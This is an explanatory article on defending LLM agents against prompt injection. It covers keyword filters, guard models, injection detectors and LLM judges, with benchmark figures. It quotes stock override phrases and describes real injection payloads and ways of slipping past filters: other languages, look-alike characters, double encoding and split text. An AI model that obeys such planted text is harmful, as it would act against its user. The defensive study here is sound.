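# Detecting prompt injection: keyword filters, guard models and dedicated classifiers

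## Prompt injection and the filters that screen for it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow their instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The term dates from 2022, and OWASP, a non-profit software security organization, now ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks to language-model applications. Much of the concern today is about agents, which are language models that can call software tools and act on the results. An agent that reads a user's inbox also reads messages from strangers, and an injected instruction could cause an agent that can make payments to pay the wrong person. Many deployments therefore use a filter to block incoming text that looks like an attack.

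### How an agent works through a task

An agent works in a loop, as described in Anthropic's developer documentation page *How the agent loop works*. The model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. It answers with text, a request to run one or more tools, or both. The surrounding software runs the tools and adds the results to the conversation. The model then reads the conversation and decides what to do next, and the cycle repeats until it gives an answer that requests no tools. In Anthropic's example, an agent fixes a program's failing tests in four rounds. It runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits the code and reruns the tests, then reports that they pass.

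*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) uses a running example of a banking task in which the user asks an agent to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a one-line confirmation. To pay the bill, the agent also has to use a tool to find out what the user owes and to whom. The text a tool returns to the agent is called tool output. The agent needs it to complete the task, but someone other than the user may have written it.

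### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance so that the database can never interpret the form's contents as part of it. David C argues that language models have no equivalent in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process treats a command differently from a document. He concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

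Developers label the parts of a conversation as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and train models to give each label a different authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that the style of a text affected which role models assigned to it more than its label did. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell trained small classifiers on the internal activity of four open models to detect which role the model assigned to a piece of text. When they put text written in the style of a user under a tool label, the classifiers still gave a probability of 76–88% that it was user text, and at most 20% that it was tool output.

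Behavioural tests support this. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of how well models keep the two apart, and every model tested scored poorly. Careful prompting and further training either failed to help much or made the models less useful. Those models are old now, and *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes frontier models as more robust but still vulnerable, especially to attackers who adapt. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the architecture so that data has a different internal representation from instructions as soon as it enters the model. Filters exist because most deployed models have no such separation.

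### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules and reveal its confidential instructions.

Indirect injection is prompt injection planted in content the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a database record. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so. The same could happen in the banking task if whoever sent the bill added a request to transfer money elsewhere.

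Prompt injections are already on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 70% of the planted instructions it confirmed were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. Many only try to confuse automated visitors, but some are hostile. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes instructions found by the security firm Forcepoint, including one to delete files and another to make a $5,000 payment. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani points out that the harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do, so an agent that can only summarise pages is a poor target. Prompt injection can also leak private data, as when a single crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an attacker.

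Kale and Vishwanath count an instruction in a tool output as an injection only if it tries to get the agent to act outside the user's request. An email asking staff to bring a laptop to a meeting contains an instruction for human readers, so it is not an attack on an agent that summarises it. Such instructions are common in email, which makes injections harder to screen for.

### Where a check can sit

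A developer can check the user's prompt before the model sees it, each tool output before it joins the conversation, and each outgoing action before it runs. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual for a Python toolkit, lists these three checks and a fourth on the final answer.

Screening the user's prompt can stop a direct injection but not an indirect one, because the planted text is still in an inbox or on a web page when the prompt is screened.

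A check on tool outputs screens for planted text before the model reads it, but it has to run after every tool call. In the set-up Liu studies, the deployment either drops the flagged output or stops the task and asks a human, so a false alarm can leave the user's task unfinished.

The check on outgoing actions examines what the agent is about to do, regardless of the text that led to it. Anthropic lets developers intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs. If a call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message and usually tries something else. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* guardrail uses a language model to judge whether each proposed call fits the user's goal, and applies a similar check to the outputs that come back. For sensitive actions, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes pausing the agent until a person or a policy approves. Checking actions misses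 attacks that involve no tool call, as when the recruiter's model approves the wrong candidate.

Developers can combine these checks. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *LlamaFirewall*, their paper on Meta's open-source toolkit for protecting agents. A travel-planning agent opens a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside address. A small classifier scans the page and discards the page if it detects the attack. If the classifier misses the attack, a larger model that audits the agent's reasoning should detect that the agent has switched from planning a trip to summarising the chat, and stop it before it sends any request.

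### Four kinds of screener

A keyword filter is a fixed list of words and patterns that flags any text matching one of them, without giving a score. Shire and Kim (2026) built one as a baseline for *PIDS-Bench*, with patterns for phrases that override instructions, attempts to extract the system's own prompt, role-play triggers and signs of encoded text. The great advantage of keyword filters is speed. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases, having judged machine-learning detectors too expensive at that scale. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so they had to review the 27,860 matches, of which they confirmed 12,075. David C argues that filters can also miss attacks, because an attacker can reword a request without limit.

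Content-safety guard models are ready-made models trained to flag harmful requests or replies by category, such as violence or hate speech. A planted request to forward an invoice may not fit any of these categories. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known model of this type. Shire and Kim note that such guard models target safety in general and that nobody has optimised them for prompt injection.

An injection detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples to flag prompt injection specifically. Some are ready-made, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and the academic model PIGuard, but a team can also train one for a single application. Detectors are small by current standards. Prompt Guard 2 has versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and Chennabasappa and colleagues measured about 92 and 19 milliseconds respectively to classify a 512-token passage on a data-centre chip. Most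 detectors take only text as input. Kale and Vishwanath study a variant called a probe, which uses the agent's internal activity. This adds little computation because the agent has already produced that activity.

The LLM judge is a general language model prompted to determine whether a text is an injection. Liu's judges receive the user's request and one tool output, and are asked whether that output is pushing the assistant towards anything beyond the request. The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Unlike a keyword list, a judge can weigh a text against the user's purpose, but it is slow, taking around a second per item by Kale and Vishwanath's estimate. Deployments often run a fast filter first and send only what it flags to a judge.

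People use the phrase "off-the-shelf guard model" for both content-safety guard models and ready-made injection detectors. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a 2025 post by Mozilla.ai, applies "off-the-shelf" to open guardrail models in general. Specialists also classify the same model differently. Shire and Kim group Prompt Guard 2 with the broad-safety models, while Liu treats it as an injection detector, so a buyer should ask what a model was trained to flag.

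### Threshold, detection rate, false-positive rate and AUROC

Injection detectors, and judges set up like Liu's, give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts flagged. One cause of a high false-positive rate is over-defence, which means flagging harmless text because it shares words or form with attacks.

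Even a small false-positive rate adds up over a long task. Anthropic says a complex job can chain dozens of tool calls. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool outputs, and the errors are independent, a task with 30 harmless outputs has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It can be badly misleading about performance at low false-positive rates. On Meta's private English test set, Chennabasappa and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.987 for the original Prompt Guard and 0.98 for the larger Prompt Guard 2. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the original caught 21.2% of attacks and Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5%. AUROC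 weights all false-positive rates from 0 to 100% equally, so the range below 1%, where a deployed filter has to operate, contributes at most 0.01 to the score. Liu and others therefore report the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

### How many flags are real

Neither rate tells an operator what share of the flags are real attacks. That also depends on how common attacks are, the base rate. If b is the share of texts that carry an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

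share of flags that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose an agent service handles a million tool outputs, 1% of which contain attacks, and its detector catches 70% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 7,000 of the 10,000 outputs with attacks and misses 3,000. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless outputs, so only 7,000 of its 16,900 flags, or 41%, are correct. That share falls as attacks become rarer, because the number of false alarms hardly changes.

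| Share of outputs attacked | Attacked outputs per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 7,000 | 9,900 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 700 | 9,990 | about 6.5% |
| 0.0008% | 8 | about 6 | about 10,000 | about 0.06% |

The 70% detection rate is realistic for a good ready-made detector, though perhaps slightly high. At a 1% false-positive rate, Liu measured detection rates for the larger Prompt Guard 2 of 69.4% on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and 57.9% on a second agent benchmark. Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who tailored the text to the detector would evade it more often.

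The right base rate is much less certain. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined nearly 200,000 real resumes and found hidden injections in about 1%. But over 90% of those were only hidden keywords or invented experience, with no instruction to the model. Counting only injections that contain instructions, the rate is nearer 0.1% or below. The table's last row comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among their 1.2 billion addresses, about eight per million. The risk to a working agent is probably higher than this rate, because their phrase search must have missed some injections and attackers will favour pages that agents are likely to visit.

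In the 1% case, cutting false positives raises the share of flags that are real more than catching more attacks does. Catching every attack at the same false-positive rate would raise that share only from 41% to 50%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1%, with detection still at 70%, would raise it to 88%. How much false flags matter depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag triggers a second check that takes about a second, checking all 16,900 takes less than five hours of computing. If the service drops flagged tool outputs instead, it loses 9,900 harmless ones, and some users' bills go unpaid.

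## How keyword filters decide and what they miss

### From raw text to a flag

A keyword filter first standardizes the text so that small differences in typing do not prevent a match. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), a paper on chatbots that look up documents before answering, describes a typical sequence. The filter converts variant Unicode characters to standard ones, collapses runs of spaces, and decodes passages in Base64 or URL encoding, which represent ordinary text as strings of letters, digits and symbols.

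The filter then compares the result with its list. Some entries are exact phrases, and others are regular expressions, which describe a family of strings, such as "ignore" followed by either "previous" or "prior". A proximity rule requires two words to occur near each other. The simplest filters flag the text if any entry matches. In the paper's framework, a filter can also respond more mildly by letting the text through with a warning attached or replacing the matching words with a neutral placeholder. However, replacing a stock opening can leave the attacker's actual request in place.

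Consider an invented filter that screens everything an office agent reads, including bills and messages from colleagues. It ignores capital letters and has three rules:

- "ignore", "disregard" or "forget", with "previous", "prior" or "above" within the next three words
- "you are now"
- "system prompt"

The first text is a bill. A line at the bottom, in capitals with extra spaces, tells the assistant to disregard all prior instructions and pay a second account. Normalising removes the extra spaces. "Prior" comes two words after "disregard", so the first rule matches and the filter flags the bill.

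A keyword filter can miss an attack that reads like an ordinary business message. For example, an attacker's note on a bill says that the supplier has changed banks and asks for the balance to go to a new account. The note matches none of the filter's rules, so the agent reads it. Adding a rule would not help much, because an honest supplier that had changed banks could send exactly the same words. Only information outside the text, such as the account number on file, can separate the two.

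The third text is a harmless question from a colleague, who pastes in a compiler warning and asks, "Can I ignore the above compiler warning if the program still runs?" The filter flags it because "above" comes two words after "ignore".

The operator could fix the third result by requiring the word "instructions" at the end of the first rule. The compiler question would then pass, but so would an attack that told the agent to ignore everything above.

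### Why one list can be both too narrow and too broad

Shire and Kim measured both faults in their keyword baseline for PIDS-Bench, published in September 2026. They wrote its four groups of patterns, for overrides, prompt extraction, role-play and encoding, before running the tests and did not adjust them afterwards. The ordinary test set has 2,070 attacks and 1,848 harmless prompts. Precision, the share of flags that are real attacks, was 1.0. Recall, or the detection rate, was 0.035, so the rules caught about 72 attacks and missed almost 2,000. Direct overrides, which should be the easiest attacks to catch with stock phrases, make up about 29% of the benchmark's attacks. Even if every attack caught was a direct override, the rules caught only about one in eight direct overrides.

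Shire and Kim also ran the rules on 1,472 hard benign examples, which are harmless texts written or chosen because they resemble attacks, on subjects such as system-prompt design and how prompt injection works. The rules flagged 337 of them (23%), more than six times the rate at which they flagged real attacks in the ordinary set. The rules had perfect precision on the ordinary set, but that is weak evidence of how they handle such texts, because its harmless prompts come mostly from collections of everyday questions and tasks. Few agents read mainly about security, so the 23% does not predict the false-alarm rate in a normal deployment either. But the rules were not trained on data, so at least some false alarms come from the vocabulary of security itself, and not only from the trigger words that trained detectors learn.

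Keyword filters miss attacks that avoid the listed words and flag harmless text that contains them. Both errors occur because a filter checks only whether certain words are present, not whether the text is meant to make the agent act outside the user's request. A filter also has no threshold to adjust, so an operator can trade one kind of error for the other only by editing the rules.

The ten patterns in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) can flag harmless text and miss attacks. They screen the reference documents that a system looks up when judging whether network activity is an attack. One pattern matches "no action required" and another matches any word containing "reclassif". Such wording is suspicious in a document that could persuade a model to dismiss an alert, but it is common in office email and accounts. The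 pattern for override phrases allows exactly one word between "ignore" and "instructions", so it matches "ignore previous instructions" but not "ignore all previous instructions". The most common injection that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web begins with the second phrase. The paper pairs its patterns with a second check that compares each document's meaning with eight example sentences.

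### How much a list catches

Keyword filters' results vary widely with how the test attacks are worded. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) tested 75 hand-written patterns from Parapet, an open-source filter, on attacks in four languages. The patterns had 99.2% precision but caught only 14.1% of the attacks.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, got much higher figures with another open-source tool, prompt-shield. The test used 8,276 attacks from three academic benchmarks that Munirathinam had not used to design the tool. Pattern rules alone caught about 92% of the attacks that explicitly override instructions, but caught 35–45% of subtler indirect injections that lack override keywords. They also caught about 99% of the data-theft attacks, although an attacker can word a leak as a routine step.

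| Filter | Attacks in the test | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Shire and Kim's four groups of rules | PIDS-Bench ordinary test set | 3.5% |
| Corll's 75 patterns | Mixed attacks in four languages | 14.1% |
| Munirathinam's pattern rules | Indirect injections without override keywords | 35–45% |
| Munirathinam's pattern rules | Explicit overrides | about 92% |

The same rules can do well on one collection and fail on another. On a public set from the company deepset, prompt-shield's rules had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.033. If false alarms were few, the rules caught only about 2% of the attacks. On NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts that contain words common in attacks, they flagged about three. Rules that require a whole phrase seldom flag a harmless text because of a single suspicious word, but they miss most attacks that don't use the phrase.

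With detection rates like the first two in the table, the operator learns very little when an output passes the filter. If 1% of tool outputs contain an attack, and a filter catches 14% of those with no false alarms, an output that passes still has a 0.86% chance of containing one.

### Other ways past the list

Rewording is the simplest way to avoid a match, but an attacker can also keep the stock phrase and disguise it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page advertising military glasses. The page contained 24 attempts at an injection intended to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a deployed ad checker, but the page is a useful catalogue of what breaks matching:

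- **Other languages.** The page repeated its command in several languages. A list of English phrases matches only the English copy, while the model can probably read them all.
- **Altered characters.** The attacker put invisible characters between letters, or swapped letters for identical-looking ones from other alphabets. Normalising can undo some of this. Standard Unicode folding converts a full-width "a" to an ordinary one, but keeps a Cyrillic "а" distinct from the Latin letter, so a filter also needs a table of look-alikes.
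- **Encoding.** A filter can decode common formats before matching, but the attacker can encode the text twice, so that one round of decoding leaves it unreadable.
- **Split text.** The attacker spread a command over several parts of the page. A filter that checks each part separately finds nothing, while the model reads the parts together. The same could happen with the name, reference and memo fields of a bank record. Checking the joined text as well as each field would close that gap.

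These disguises were rare in the attacks that Unit 42 recorded. Instructions in several languages made up 2.1% of the methods and split text 1.8%. Social engineering, such as presenting a command as a security update or a compliance test, made up 85.2%. Disguised attacks may be undercounted, since a scanner records only the attacks it detects. A keyword filter may also miss social engineering, because an attacker can invent a new pretext without using any phrase on the list.

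### Stock phrases on live web pages

Keyword filters have some use because real attackers use stock phrases. Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and two indexes of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of them, and 99% contained direct instructions for the model to abandon its task. Of the Common Crawl pages for which they could retrieve a copy from a year earlier, 65% already contained an injection then.

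This evidence for a short list is partly circular, because Khodayari and colleagues found these injections by searching for stock phrases and so could not count any that used none of them. They describe their figures as a lower bound. Most of the injections they found were also not the kind an operator fears most. More than half tried to disrupt the model's output, for example by demanding random numbers, and only 13 tried to extract data. In 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised affected pages, even small models reading plain text obeyed only 8% of the time.

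In April 2026, Google's threat-intelligence teams reported a similar search of Common Crawl. Most of the raw matches were harmless, often research papers or educational posts about prompt injection. The teams therefore used phrase matching only to find candidates, then had the Gemini model classify each one's intent and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a small number of malicious injections, mostly unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

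Forcepoint found ten injections on live sites by searching for phrases such as "if you are an LLM". Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, argues that a filter has to consider the context of a match, including whether the phrase is hidden from human readers and whether it addresses an AI as a command or appears as an example. Nine of the ten injections were in parts of the page that a visitor would not see, such as code comments. Khodayari and colleagues also used location. They accepted every match in a page's HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, as a real injection, because a stock phrase has almost no innocent reason to be there.

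An agent's filter often cannot use this clue because many tools convert a page to plain text before the agent reads it, which removes the markup showing that a line was hidden. Emails and database records may never have had such markup. The conversion also makes the attack more effective. Across all 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that injections succeeded 3.9% of the time in plain text and 1.1% of the time when the model received the page's HTML.

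### When a keyword filter is worth having

Keyword filters take very little compute. Corll's patterns took under a millisecond per text, while the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 took a median of 49 milliseconds on the same machine. Long lists can be fast too. Khodayari and colleagues used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which searches for every phrase in a single pass, so the search time depends on the length of the text and barely on the number of phrases.

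The decisions are also easy to audit. The same text always gets the same result, and a log can record which rule matched which words, so the operator can find and change the rule behind a false alarm. Corll adds that the first screener should not be something that text can persuade. An LLM judge could follow instructions in the text it screens, while a keyword filter has no instructions for an attacker to override.

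Speed alone doesn't justify choosing a keyword list. Corll also trained a small classifier on short character sequences, and it too ran in under a millisecond. It caught 96% of attacks with 88.5% precision, though it flagged about half of a separate set of harmless security documents. A team with good training data could get most of the list's speed advantage without its very low detection rate. Teams without such data can still write a few rules in an afternoon and add another as soon as a new stock phrase starts to circulate.

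The right response to a match depends on what the agent reads. Override phrases should rarely appear in bank records, so blocking every match there would block few legitimate tasks. An agent that works for software developers or a security team will often see these phrases in documentation and incident reports, so its matches should go to a second check, as Google's did.

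## What ready-made guard models are trained to recognise

Operators can read a keyword filter's list to see what it looks for, but they have to work out what a ready-made model looks for from the labels its maker used in training. Content-safety guard models are trained to recognise harmful requests and replies, and injection detectors to recognise attempts to override a model's instructions. An email that politely asks an agent to forward an invoice may not fit either category.

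### How a content-safety guard model reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is a general language model that Meta fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of one task. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the prompt for Llama Guard 4, a version with 12 billion parameters that runs on a single GPU. The prompt contains the task, a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge only the last message from one role, either "User" or "Agent". The developer leaves out the agent's reply when checking a user's request, but includes both when checking the reply, because the request gives context.

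The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line with the codes of the categories the text violates. In *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the documentation for an earlier version, Meta uses the probability of the answer's first token as a score, so developers can also set a threshold.

Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories. They include violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, defamation, hate, self-harm, sexual content and false information about elections. The others are privacy, intellectual property, specialised financial, medical or legal advice, and abuse of a code interpreter (a tool that runs code the model writes). Every definition describes content that AI models should not create.

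### Why a polite request falls in no category

Suppose an email in the user's inbox asks the assistant to forward last month's invoice to an outside address. Three categories come close:

- **Non-violent crimes** include fraud and scams, but the email mentions neither.
- **Privacy** covers sensitive information about private individuals. The email contains none, and an invoice between two companies may not either.
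- **Code interpreter abuse** covers attempts to crash or break out of the software that runs the model's code, which forwarding a file does not do.

Under Meta's definitions, "safe" is the correct answer.

If an email asks an agent to forward an invoice, the request is an attack only because the user did not write it. Llama Guard's prompt can't show this because its only roles are "User" and "Agent", so a developer who screens the email has to present it as a message from one of them. Presented as the user's message, it looks like a user asking for their own invoice. Checking the agent's reply afterwards doesn't help either, because the text of a reply confirming that the invoice was forwarded is harmless.

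Llama Guard can still catch an injection that asks for something harmful in itself, such as a scam message. Developers can also edit its categories and add one for instructions that come from a third party. Llama Guard would then be an LLM judge on a task it was not built for, and the input would still have to show who wrote which text.

Other content-safety models work in much the same way. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) describe the main families as classifiers that read a prompt, or a prompt and its reply, and predict a single verdict word. They argue that training on that one word encourages shortcuts. In one of their examples, moving the phrase "credit card details" within a request changed the verdict. Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, measures whether the text is more probable under the label "safe" or "unsafe", and its confidence matches its accuracy better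 than the confidence of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard does. But they trained it on the same kind of data, examples labelled for harm, so predicting those labels more accurately would not help with the invoice request, which is harmless by the same definitions.

### How an injection detector reads a text

Most ready-made injection detectors are encoders, models that classify text instead of writing it. Meta built both generations of Prompt Guard on versions of DeBERTa, an encoder from Microsoft. The security company Protect AI also used a DeBERTa model for its detector, which researchers usually call ProtectAI.

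An encoder splits a text into tokens and computes a list of numbers for each token, using the tokens on both sides of it. A final layer turns the result into a probability for each label. The maker fine-tunes the encoder by showing it labelled examples and adjusting its parameters until it gives the right labels. The model card (the documentation published with a model) for the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, lists the training data as harmless web text, ordinary prompts and instructions, public collections of attacks, attacks that Meta generated, and attacks from Meta's own testers. The model is small enough to run without a GPU.

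Both versions of Prompt Guard accept at most 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words, while a web page or a long email thread can run to thousands. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. However, the sample function in the Prompt Guard 1 card cuts off everything after token 512. A developer who copied the function without splitting the text first would leave the rest unscreened, and an attacker could put an instruction there.

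Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, split each long text into 512-token pieces and kept the highest score. This covers the whole text but gives the detector more chances to be wrong. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and the errors are independent, it will flag 9.6% of harmless 5,000-token pages, which are ten pieces each. A cut can also split an injection between two pieces. Overlapping the pieces would reduce that risk but add more pieces to scan.

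### The missing request and tools

The detector also lacks information that splitting can't supply. In the set-up that Shire and Kim define for PIDS-Bench, the detector gets a single string and keeps no memory between checks, so it can't take into account what the user asked for. If the user asked the agent to do whatever their accountant's latest email requests, an email asking for last month's invoice is part of the task. If the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, the same email may be an attack.

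Whether a request is a threat also depends on the agent's tools. For example, a request to forward an invoice is no threat to an agent that cannot send email. Fomin notes that Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard cannot represent tool schemas, which describe what each tool does and what inputs it takes.

Even if a developer pastes the user's request into the string ahead of the email, there is little reason to expect Prompt Guard to compare the two, because Meta's list of training data does not include requests paired with tool outputs. Meta acknowledges in the Prompt Guard 1 card that the same input can be harmless or malicious depending on the application.

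### From an injection label to explicit attacks

Prompt Guard 1 labelled text as benign, injection or jailbreak. A jailbreak was text that explicitly tried to override the system prompt or the model's training. An injection was text with "out of place" commands or instructions directed at a language model. Meta's example of an injection, an aside asking the model to recommend one product over all others, contains no override phrase.

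Meta kept the injection and jailbreak labels separate because users and third parties write different things. Users need freedom in how they phrase a request, so Meta suggested filtering their messages only for jailbreaks. Web pages and tool outputs should rarely contain anything that looks like a prompt, so Meta suggested adding the two probabilities and filtering on the total. In the card's example, a tool output reporting a successful login scored 0.02, while one telling the assistant to send the user to another site for a password reset scored 0.97.

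On a set of difficult indirect injections that Meta had not used in training, Prompt Guard 1 caught 71.4% and flagged 1.0% of similar documents without injections. That is a good result for such a small detector, but Meta dropped the injection label from the next version. Meta explains in *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the model card for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, that the label was "too broad to be useful" in practice. Chennabasappa and colleagues add that it caused too many false positives when the detector had no information about the user's intent or the application's purpose. Neither explanation includes figures.

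A comment in Meta's own sample code describes the combined score as the probability that a text contains any embedded instructions, "malicious or benign". A high score may be a good warning sign on an encyclopedia page, but in an inbox it would flag ordinary requests between colleagues.

Prompt Guard 2 labels text as benign or malicious. A text is malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to succeed. Chennabasappa and colleagues name three tactics: phrases that override instructions, text that assigns the model a rogue role, and special formatting that imitates the markers in a model's internal prompt. They argue that a small classifier suits these tactics because they are explicit and repetitive.

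A detector that sees only the text cannot distinguish a colleague's request from an attacker's if both use the same words. Prompt Guard 1's injection label could flag both, while Prompt Guard 2 should pass both and flag only text that looks like an attack regardless of who wrote it. By Meta's definition, the email about the invoice is benign.

Meta also added a training penalty for excessive confidence on harmless examples. Ordinary training can make a classifier extremely confident about such examples because of quirks in the data, and that confidence may not carry over to new text. Meta credits the penalty for the new version's much higher detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate on its private test. The card also gives the larger model's AUROC as 0.998, while Chennabasappa and colleagues give 0.98. The difference is probably due to a misprint.

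Meta's private test contains explicit attacks, the kind Prompt Guard 2 is meant to catch. Mozilla.ai lists three other tests on its documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, and in the two that contain attacks, the results depended heavily on the kind of attack. Prompt Guard 2 caught 97% of the attacks in Gandalf, a set of attempts to make a model reveal a password. On the deepset collection its F1 score was only 0.235, which means it caught about 13% of the attacks if it raised few false alarms. In the third test, NotInject, it flagged about 3% of the harmless texts.

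### Ready-made models on PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim compared two ready-made DeBERTa injection detectors, ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI, with Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* describes the last of these, a one-billion-parameter model, as trained on 13 hazard categories. They used each model as released, at its default threshold. They also ran ProtectAI at 0.002, the threshold that gave the best F1 score on a separate part of the benchmark.

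| Model | Attacks caught | F1 | Hard benign examples flagged | Reformatted harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, threshold 0.5 | 85.8% | 0.904 | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| ProtectAI, threshold 0.002 | 91.3% | 0.929 | 32.2% | 66.5% |
| DeBERTa-PI, threshold 0.5 | 94.4% | 0.804 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | 0.539 | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 0.569 | 18.0% | 22.2% |

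Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard have similar F1 scores but fail differently. The number of false alarms on the 1,848 ordinary harmless prompts can be calculated from F1 and the share of attacks caught. Prompt Guard 2 raised almost none, so its low score comes from missed attacks. Llama Guard flagged about 6% of these prompts and ProtectAI about 5%.

Meta's definition may explain Prompt Guard 2's misses, though Shire and Kim do not break down the model's result by type of attack. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of the benchmark's attacks. Direct overrides and role-play make up about 44% of the attacks. The rest include attacks that build a false context, ask for protected content or plant text in a tool call, and these need not contain an explicit override.

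Prompt Guard 2 did even worse on 1,000 attacks that Shire and Kim had a language model write in the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and programming. Its F1 score was 0.19, so it caught only about a tenth of the attacks if it raised few false alarms. Llama Guard scored 0.79 on the same set, much better than on the ordinary attacks. Perhaps many of the 1,000 attacks asked for private records or specialist advice, which Llama Guard's categories cover.

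Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard flagged fewer of the hard benign examples than ProtectAI, and far fewer than two detectors that Shire and Kim trained on PIDS-Bench's own data, which flagged 38% and 47%. Shire and Kim take the gap between Meta's models and their own detectors as a sign that over-defence is worst in detectors trained specifically on injections. But Meta's models also caught less than half as many attacks as any of the other three detectors, and a model that flags less of everything will raise fewer false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 still flagged 15% of the hard benign examples, which is high for a model that flagged almost no ordinary prompts.

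The last column of the table covers harmless texts from the hard benign set that Shire and Kim reformatted. They wrapped each text in JSON, which many tool outputs use, padded it with other text, or gave it a prefix that resembled a system prompt. DeBERTa-PI flagged all of them, even at a threshold of 0.986.

These figures do not show which detector would catch the most attacks at the same false-positive rate, and Shire and Kim warn against comparing the groups of models directly. They left out AUROC for Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard because, they say, neither gives a continuous score. But Prompt Guard 2 outputs a probability, and Meta describes how to get one from Llama Guard. A fairer test would lower Prompt Guard 2's threshold until it flagged as many harmless prompts as ProtectAI, then compare how many attacks each caught.

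### Indirect and agent attacks at equal false-positive rates

Fomin, of the agent-security company Zenity, tested Prompt Guard 2, the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and an LLM judge based on Llama 3.1 8B on about 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets. The texts included indirect attacks, with instructions planted in emails, code and tables, and agent attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants the instruction in a tool's response.

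Fomin compared each model with a probe on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. For each test dataset, Fomin trained the probe only on the other datasets. Fomin then set the probe's threshold so that it flagged the same share of ordinary prompts and emails as the model it was compared with.

| Model | False-positive rate | Indirect attacks caught | Probe, same rate | Agent attacks caught | Probe, same rate |
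|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% | not tested | 24.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.0% | 27.4% | 60.4% | not tested | 87.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 4.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |

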